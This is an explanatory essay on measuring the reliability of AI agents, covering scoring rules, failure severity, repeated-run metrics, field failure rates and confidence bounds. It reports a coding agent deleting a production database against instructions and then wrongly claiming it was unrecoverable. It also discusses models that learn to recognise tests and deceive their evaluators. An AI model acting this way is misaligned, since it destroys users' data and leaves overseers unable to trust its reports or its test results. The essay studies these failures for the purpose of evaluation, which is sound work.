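People who say that AI fails by degrees may mean any of three things. A model's performance can fall gradually, as when damage to a network makes it predict text slightly worse. Its output can be partly right, as when a summary covers nine points out of ten. Or the harm can grow with the number of errors, as when every wrong invoice costs a company the same small amount. Failure that is gradual in one sense may not be gradual in the next, since a slightly worse model may write one wrong digit that invalidates a tax return.

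A manager who wants an overview of a market can probably use a report in which 95% of the statements are true. But if a report recommends a drug and the dose is among the false statements, it could harm a patient. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which cited works that don't exist and quoted a court ruling that was invented, both apparently written by AI. A reader who wanted the general argument may have lost little, but a lawyer who repeated the quotation to a judge would have been in serious trouble.

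How much the product rule matters also depends on how the agent's work is used. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong. By the product rule, it has a 37% chance of getting them all right. If each error costs $50 to fix, the expected cost is $50, and the company needn't care that a perfect batch is unlikely. But suppose the invoices support a single tax claim, and the tax office rejects the claim if it contains any error, which costs the company $5,000. The expected cost is then about $3,170, because there is a 63% chance of at least one error.

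### How a scoring rule creates a threshold

Researchers face the same choice when they score a test. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, the answer is correct only if every token is right, which happens with probability p¹⁰. A researcher could instead count the wrong tokens, which average 10 × (1 − p) per answer.

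| Accuracy per token | Answers exactly right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, raising accuracy per token from 90% to 99% raises the exact-match score from about 35% to 90%. Someone who saw only that score might mistake the model's gradual improvement for a sudden ability to do the task.

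In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument against claims that large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped at the larger sizes. The jump disappeared when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens. When they used enough test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed unable to do the problems got a few right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

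According to a footnote in the paper, the tokens aren't really independent, but accuracy still fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, which is close to what the product rule predicts for tokens.

Later researchers found jumps that the scoring rule doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of exam questions during training. Performance improved sharply once the models' average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under measures that give partial credit. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add, changing only the random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters, again under a continuous measure. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score accounts for some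 reported jumps but not all.

A smooth score doesn't always make progress predictable either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. For about 90% of the questions on one science test, the probability a model assigned to the right answer rose closely with the computing power used in training. That share fell to 40% when the researchers measured the probability relative to only the listed choices, because the result then also depended on the probability assigned to each wrong choice. Using the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities close to the truth, didn't restore the close relationship with computing power.

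The 2023 argument is largely right about what a jump in a score reveals about a model, but it doesn't show that a user can ignore the jump. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that exact match is probably what people care about in tasks such as unscrambling a word, and that the number of wrong tokens is a poor guide to it. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) applies the same formula to items with several fields. If an agent gets each of an invoice's four fields right 95% of the time, independently, 81% of its invoices are entirely right. If the accuracy of each field rose only from 95% to 99%, that share would rise to 96%, and a company that needs all four fields before it can pay would notice the improvement.

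### How bad the failures are

A test that counts only passes and failures can't show how many of the failures would do harm. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected pieces of real work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, engineering designs and nursing notes. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Where they had preferred the professional's work to GPT-5's, the researchers asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was.

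| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Better than the human's after all | 23% |
| Acceptable, but the human's was better | 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | 26% |
| Catastrophic if somebody used it | 3% |

Nearly half of the "failures" were usable, and in almost a quarter of them the new expert disagreed that the model had lost. The researchers told the experts to call work catastrophic if it was harmful or dangerously wrong, for example if it insulted a customer, gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

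These percentages cover only the cases GPT-5 lost. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human 47.6% of the time, so GPT-5 must have lost at least 52% of its comparisons. If none of GPT-5's winning or tied work was catastrophic, between about 1.6% and 3% of all its work was.

The 220 tasks were worth $398 each on average, at the wages of the people who normally do them. If 2% of the results were catastrophic and nobody caught them, an average cost of $20,000 per catastrophe would cancel the entire value of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that experts could save time and money by trying a model first and fixing what it gets wrong, but they note that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The saving therefore depends heavily on whether the expert reviewing the work catches the catastrophic results.

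### Gradual damage or a few large losses

In *GDPval*, each model submitted its work once. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studied what happens when people give a model the same document repeatedly. It tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Every edit had a matching reverse edit. For example, a model had to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. After each round trip, a program written for the document's field compared the result with the original and gave a score from 0 to 100%. Each run had ten round trips, or 20 edits.

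On average, the models lost half the content by the end. The table shows the three best models and what the product rule would predict if every round trip preserved the same share of content as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Product-rule prediction | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% | 50% |
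| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% | 55% |

Individual runs decline in sudden drops, even though the average scores fall smoothly enough to look like graceful degradation. Large losses, meaning drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip, accounted for more than 80% of the damage in every model. A model typically returned a document almost intact several times and then ruined a good part of it at once. The better models made about as many small errors as the others, but their large losses came later and less often.

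GPT-5.4's average loss of 28% of a document misleads users about what to expect from a single run. In 45% of its runs there was no large loss, while many of the remaining documents must have lost far more than 28%.

The risk of a first large loss also fell during the runs. Among GPT-5.4 runs that had not yet had such a loss, the risk was 13.9% in the first round trip and under 5% per round trip in the last three. As with METR's tasks, a mixture of easy and hard documents could explain this, since 17 of the 19 models handled Python code with almost no loss. Most documents also had fewer than ten edits, so some edits were repeated.

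The size of a drop in the score doesn't measure harm. For recipes, the program gives 40% of the score to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. A recipe that lost all its tips would count as a large loss, though anybody could still cook from it. The score would fall by less if the recipe lost only a tip to leave out the nuts for guests who are allergic to them, but that omission could be fatal.

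Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly changed it. A reader is more likely to notice a missing page than an altered figure, so the strongest models' errors may be harder to catch.

A careful user would check the documents between edits, but nobody did so in this test. Giving four of the models simple file-editing tools lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average, though Laban and colleagues say a more sophisticated agent might do better. The figures will also date quickly, since OpenAI's models went from 14.7% to 71.5% on this test in 16 months.

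### Probability times severity

Engineers combine how often a system fails with how much each failure costs. In its simplest form,

Risk = P(failure) × expected severity of a failure

Suppose one agent fails on 5% of tasks and each failure causes 1 unit of loss, so its expected loss is 0.05 units per task. Another fails on only 0.1% of tasks, but each failure causes 1,000 units of loss, so its expected loss is 1 unit per task. The second agent's expected loss is 20 times as high, even though it is more reliable under the product rule, with a 90% chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a failure, compared with less than 1% for the first.

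Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, separates the failure from the harm:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

F is a failure, H is harm resulting from it, and S is the severity of that harm. A safeguard can lower the middle factor. If a person reviews the second agent's work and stops 98% of its failures before they do harm, its expected loss falls from 1 unit to 0.02, which is less than the first agent's, even though the second agent still fails as often. Srivastava presents the formula as an identity, not as a tested way to forecast losses. The formula also leaves out harm that occurs without a failure, as in Leveson's accidents.

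Average loss can be a poor measure of the risk of ruin. Without the reviewer, the second agent has a 63% chance of causing at least one loss of 1,000 units in 1,000 tasks. A large bank could treat such a loss as a routine expense, but it would bankrupt a firm with reserves of 500 units. The first agent would cost the same firm about 50 units, spread over the whole period.

Severity is also harder to measure than frequency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) used a language model to rate each of an agent's errors from 0 to 10. The model's instructions list wrong output as low severity and hitting a limit on the number of requests as medium. That ranking may be sensible for a general test, but a company would surely prefer a payment delayed by a request limit to one sent to the wrong account. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) bases its severity ratings on how far the harm could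 spread, whether anyone could reverse or detect it, and how independently the agent was acting. It describes these ratings as illustrative and unvalidated. The people whom the errors would harm are better placed to set the ratings.

The rarest failures may not appear in a test. If an agent fails disastrously once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of missing it, while a billion uses would produce about a thousand disastrous failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how to forecast such failures by scoring how close each test input came to causing one. The forecast will be too low if users send a rare kind of input that the test didn't include.

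This suggests that a company should decide where it needs very high reliability rather than try to achieve it everywhere. A commenter on the forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* similarly argues that the question is what "we want many nines on". The bookkeeping agent might need 99.99% reliability on account numbers but only 95% on the wording of its emails.

### Losses that nobody can undo

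In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his production database, which held live business records. He had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

The deletion would have been an absorbing failure if there had been no usable copy of the database. Whether there was one depended on Replit's systems, not on the agent's actions, and the agent was wrong about those systems. Testing the agent alone could have shown how often it deleted databases, but not how often customers permanently lost one.

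Srivastava would treat any system that can cause irreversible harm as high-consequence, even if it has a safeguard. Safeguards can fail, although this rule seems overcautious when they work. Suppose an agent deletes the database in one job out of 1,000 and the backup fails independently 1% of the time. One job in 100,000 then ends in permanent loss. If the backup stopped working six months ago and nobody noticed, the figure is one in 1,000.

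### Failures that nobody notices

Reliability engineers call a broken backup of this kind a hidden failure. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the term with car tyres. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices it at once, but a flat spare stays hidden until the driver needs it. MIRI argues against building AI that is smarter than people, and the essay's author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil.

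People can usually limit the damage from a failure they notice, while the damage from a hidden one can keep growing. If an agent puts a supplier in the wrong tax category and the software rejects the entry, somebody corrects it that day. If the software accepts the entry, the company may file twelve wrong monthly returns before an auditor finds the mistake. Each return contains the same small error, and the cost comes mostly from how long the error lasted.

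The main risk the essay describes is that training could turn evident failures into hidden ones. Developers sometimes put a model in a staged situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If it deceives them, they learn something important. But if they then train it to pass such tests, they may teach it to recognise tests or to deceive more skilfully. The essay argues that this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The risk is still a good reason to keep some tests out of training.

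### Extreme outcomes on a risk matrix

The essay also describes the risk matrix, a grid on which engineers place each danger by its probability and its consequences. They usually round the probability to the nearest power of ten and sort injuries into classes, from first aid to death. Managers can then compare a valve that scalds a worker about once in ten years with an explosion that maims someone once in a thousand years, and decide which to deal with first. The author estimates that the highest risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death in a year.

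The essay then puts human extinction from AI on the same grid, with a probability of 5 to 10%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The physicist Arthur Compton said he would have left the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above 3 in a million. The essay concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work immediately.

The 5 to 10% figure is an opinion, as the essay admits. Engineers can estimate how often a refinery valve sticks because they have watched thousands of valves for decades, but nobody has ever observed a superintelligent machine, so there is no data on how often one would kill everyone. The essay also acknowledges that the survey figure covers the whole field over an unstated period, while entries on a risk matrix normally give the risk per year.

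When the harm is this large, the result depends on the guessed probability. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. At Compton's limit it means 24,000, and at one in a billion it means eight. The author replies that the risk would be unacceptable even if the true probability were a few powers of ten lower. This is right, and a lack of failure data is no evidence that the risk is small. But a reader who thinks the probability is one in a billion will put AI in a different part of the grid, and the grid can't show whether that reader or the author is right.

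## How to measure the reliability of a deployed AI system

A company that uses an AI agent can count the agent's failures. It first has to decide what counts as a failure, because that choice can greatly change the result. When METR scored cheating in three different ways, it got three very different time horizons for the same model. The company then needs repeated tests, records from actual use, and an idea of how much a record with no failures proves.

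### Why average accuracy misleads

Most tests run an agent once on each task and report the share of tasks it completed. Suppose two agents both score 90%, but one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. If a tester runs each task eight times, the first agent will succeed on all eight attempts for about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), and the second for 90%.

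These figures are the agents' pass^8. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* credits the measure to Yao and colleagues, who published τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, in 2024. If p is an agent's chance of success on a given task, pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all the tasks. An agent with 90% accuracy can have a pass^8 from 43% to 90%. The product rule gives the lower limit, which applies only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task.

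A tester with only a few runs per task shouldn't simply raise the observed success rate to the power k. If an agent succeeds on four runs out of five, 0.8² suggests a pass^2 of 64%. But only six of the ten possible pairs of runs consist of two successes, so the better estimate is 60%. For c successes in n runs, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The tester then averages the result over all tasks.

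Pass^k describes repeated attempts at one task, not a batch of different tasks. Both agents have the same 43% chance of completing eight different tasks chosen at random from a large set. The second agent is still the better choice because it always fails on the same tasks, so the company can identify them and give them to a person.

Some developers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, instead of pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. *Claw-Eval* (2026) randomly disrupted an agent's calls to simulated services with server errors, refusals or delays of a few seconds. As the share of disrupted calls rose from zero to 60%, pass@3 barely changed, while pass^3 fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 handled the disruptions best, but the gap between its two scores still grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points. A high pass@3 is useful if something, such as a proof checker, can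 pick out the successful attempt, but it is of little use to a company whose agent has already paid the wrong customer on the first attempt.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, proposes four dimensions of reliability and twelve measures, drawing on how aviation, nuclear power and other industries assess safety.

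| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, used the same kinds of action, took them in the same order, and used similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survived tool failures, changes in data formats and tool names, and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its success rate, whether it was higher on tasks the agent got right, and a score that combines the two |
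| Safety | How often the agent kept to its rules, and how severe its violations were |

One measure of how consistent an agent's outcomes are on a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The score drops quickly as results become mixed, so four successes in five runs gives only 0.36. Robustness to rewording is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when testers reword the requests. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

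Predictability needs more than one measure. Suppose two agents each get 70% of refund decisions right. One reports 70% confidence every time, which matches its success rate but doesn't show which decisions to check. The other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its percentages are less accurate, but a manager could catch all the mistakes by sending every low-confidence decision to a clerk. The combined measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and subtracts the result from 1. The first agent scores 0.79 and the second 0.97.

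The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score, calculated as the probability of a violation times its severity, because including it in the average could hide a rare disaster.

#### What the tests found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks for facts that take web searches, files and several steps of reasoning to find, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the requests, disrupted the tools and asked the agents how confident they were.

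Accuracy rose steadily across the two years of model releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

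Newer models, especially Anthropic's, were better at estimating their overall success rate but not reliably better at identifying wrong answers. On GAIA, this second ability hadn't noticeably improved and was worse in some of the latest models. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rewording a request still lowered some models' accuracy, particularly on GAIA, whereas nearly all models coped well with tool failures. But the tool test was mild. The test software interfered with 20% of calls, then tried up to three times to complete each of those calls itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, according to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. All three attempts fail about 10% of the time, so an agent would have met a fault in only about 2% of its calls. The agents in *Claw-Eval* faced far more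 disruption, which may be why they became so much less consistent.

#### Whether reliability lags behind capability

The finding that reliability has barely improved depends on an unusual meaning of the word. Suppose an old model always fails a task and a new one succeeds half the time. By Carhart's definition, reliability on that task has risen from 0 to 50%. By the Princeton measure, outcome consistency has fallen from 1 to 0, because the old model always got the same result and the new one is evenly split between success and failure. A model's consistency can therefore fall at first as it improves on hard tasks. The finding is good evidence that agents' failures remain hard to predict, but it doesn't mean that newer agents fail as often as older ones.

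Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan intended this separation. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first draft, they write that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails and reliability concerns how it fails. They don't claim to have replaced the engineers' definition, but they think it can't yet be applied to agents because it needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. That is a fair objection to a single reliability figure for a general-purpose model, but a much weaker one for one shop's refund assistant, since the shop can write down all three.

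Sufficiently accurate agents would also be consistent, which is a natural objection to measuring reliability separately. An agent with 95% accuracy can't have an outcome consistency below 0.81, and at 99% the minimum is 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern, and they doubt that current methods will get there. They admit that they could be wrong, and that the choice of measures is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, so they reject the forecast of perfect reliability within three years that they get by extending the trend in a straight line.

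The first draft, from February 2026, covered 14 models. Readers then found a mistake in its calculation of outcome consistency, so the blog post's range of 30 to 75% is out of date. The corrected version still describes consistency as low. Other researchers have begun to use the measures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of them to five OpenAI coding agents and argues that a test can remain useful after agents' accuracy on it stops rising.

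Both Princeton tests are narrow, and a language model judged the safety violations. The researchers also switched off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, so these models may be less consistent in ordinary use.

### Rates from field data

A laboratory test can't show how an agent performs with real customers, so a company needs to count failures and measure exposure, the amount of use in which they occurred. Hong and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in miles for a self-driving car and in number of calls for an algorithm. A news database of AI incidents doesn't measure exposure, so a rise in reports could mean that systems have become worse or just that more people use them.

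Pan and colleagues show how to calculate disengagement rates, using data on self-driving cars that four companies tested on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The companies reported 479 disengagements, occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues divided the number of disengagements by the miles driven and estimated how each company's rate changed from month to month. The 95% intervals in the last column are based on their standard errors.

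| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but its cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's about 98,000. Zoox's rate per mile was seven times as high.

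Waymo's rate seems to fall by 2% a month, which would add up to a 40% drop over two years. Whether this is real improvement depends on how much the monthly counts vary by chance. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, in which events occur independently and the variance of a count equals its average:

N ~ Poisson(m × exp(α + βt))

Here N is the number of disengagements in month t, m is the miles driven that month, and β is the monthly trend. For Waymo, β is −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, so the trend is almost two standard errors below zero, which would be weak evidence of improvement.

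But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was 2.03 times what this model predicts, which could happen if disengagements came in clusters. If every underlying problem caused two disengagements, for example, 224 disengagements would contain only as much information as 112 independent events. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which raised it to 0.016. This puts the trend only 1.3 standard errors below zero, so they recommend that Waymo keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain statistically significant after the same correction.

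The number of disengagements is an imperfect measure of crashes or danger. It includes early takeovers by cautious drivers when there was no danger, and it can miss hazardous behavior if nobody takes over. The mix of routes and vehicles also changed, so even a clear fall in the rate doesn't prove that the software improved. The data are now seven years old, so they are more useful for showing the method than for assessing today's cars.

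Pan and colleagues know of no public collection of field records for AI agents that includes exposure, meaning how much the agents were used. Until one exists, each company has to estimate its agent's failure rate from its own logs.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the product rule gives the chance of this result as (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when p is 1%. An agent with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass every run, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is close to zero.

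For n clean runs, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is approximately 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and the 99.999% accuracy at the top of Rabanser and colleagues' range would take about 300,000. One failure raises the requirement. To support a limit of 1% after a single failure, the tester needs about 470 runs instead of 300.

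Repeated runs of the same few tasks give less evidence about a system's failure rate than the same number of runs on different tasks. In the hazard-statement experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 3.3%. But they covered only nine substances. If the model always gave the same result for a given substance, the runs amount to nine tests, and the limit is 28%. When Tunctürk and colleagues reanalysed their data by substance, the upper end of their range for the failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

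#### When testing cannot reach the target

The forum writer alyssavance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, estimates that American drivers have roughly one road death per 100 million miles. To show from road testing alone that its cars were at least as safe, a carmaker would need 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's 2.7 million miles were less than 1% of that.

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that it would take too long to show by testing that software on which lives depend is reliable enough. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 computers running day and night. They also argued that combining separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers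 would have to know that the programs fail independently, and testing that at such low failure rates would take just as long.

A test's official answers also have to be more accurate than the system being tested. If 1% of them are wrong, a system that gets everything right will appear to fail 1% of the time. alyssavance points out that a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits can't measure reliability much above 99.9%, because a handful of the digits are ambiguous.

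#### When the test differs from use

These limits hold only if the test resembles actual use. Suppose a refund assistant fails on 0.5% of simple requests and 8% of disputed ones. If a tenth of the test requests are disputed, the assistant's failure rate in the test is 1.25%. If disputed requests rise to 40% after Christmas, the rate becomes 3.5%, even though the assistant has not changed. Engineers call the mix of requests an operational profile, and a company can estimate it from its logs.

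Updates limit how much evidence can be collected about any one version of a model. A company that handles 1,000 requests a month and gets a new model every month has at most 1,000 requests from which to judge each version. Even if all of them go well, it can only conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Evidence from older versions is still of some use if the new version is similar, but somebody has to check that it is.

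An agent might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a danger MIRI's essay raised about training models to pass staged tests. In that case, 3,000 clean runs would show only how the agent behaves when it detects a test, and more runs of the same kind would not reveal its usual behaviour. A company can make its tests look like ordinary work, but it should also check a random sample of the agent's real work and compare the two failure rates.

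### A report for a refund assistant

Pan and colleagues suggest setting out the evidence for a system in a standard form before giving it more autonomy. The example below adapts their headings to an online shop's refund assistant. The shop and all its figures are invented.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Required function | Pay refunds that the shop's policy allows, refuse the others, and pass unclear cases to a clerk who replies within one working day |
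| Minor failure | Correct decision, but a confusing reply |
| Moderate failure | Valid refund refused, invalid refund paid, or wrong amount |
| Serious failure | Money sent to the wrong person, at an average loss of $300 |
| Critical failure | Another customer's personal details revealed |
| Operational envelope | Requests in English about orders less than 90 days old; refunds up to $500; named versions of the model, prompt, policy and payment tool; no business accounts |
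| Repeated tests | 300 tasks, five runs each: 94% of runs succeeded, and all five runs succeeded on 81% of tasks; no serious or critical failures |
| Changed conditions | 91% of runs succeeded with reworded requests, and 88% when one call in ten to the payment tool failed |
| Exposure | 40,000 requests in three months, of which staff checked 2,000 at random |
| Field failures | 60 minor, 38 moderate, 1 serious and no critical failures among the 2,000 |
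| Recovery | The shop holds payments for 24 hours; staff stopped 41 of 50 wrong payments that testers had planted |
| Retesting | After any change to the model, prompt, policy or tools; after any serious or critical failure; or if the share of disputed requests rises by 10 percentage points |

The repeated tests are useful mainly for finding which tasks fail. Suppose the assistant succeeded every time on 243 tasks, sometimes on 51, and never on six, all of which involved orders partly paid with a gift card. The shop can send those orders to a clerk and remove them from the assistant's operating envelope, which raises the success rate on the remaining tasks to about 96%. The shop can't do the same for the 51 inconsistent tasks unless it finds something they have in common.

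The 1,500 test runs had no serious failures. Because each task appears five times, the cautious upper limit on the serious failure rate is about 1%, based on 300 independent tests, rather than the 0.2% that 1,500 independent tests would give. The field sample is more informative here. It had one serious failure in 2,000 requests, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.24%, or 95 failures among the 40,000 requests. At $300 per failure, the cost is at most about 71 cents a request. If the 24-hour hold catches 82% of wrong payments, as it did with the planted ones, that limit falls to 13 cents. Staff may find planted errors easier to spot than real ones, so the shop should also record how many real errors they stop.

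Checking a random sample matters because complaints would give a biased count of failures. A customer who is refused a refund will probably complain, but one who receives $80 too much probably won't.

The report provides the least assurance about critical failures. Staff found none in 2,000 requests, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, which would mean 60 customers' details revealed in three months. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, staff would have to check about 300,000 requests and find no failures. The shop would do better to change the order database so that it returns only the verified customer's records. Engineers can test that restriction directly, and it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.
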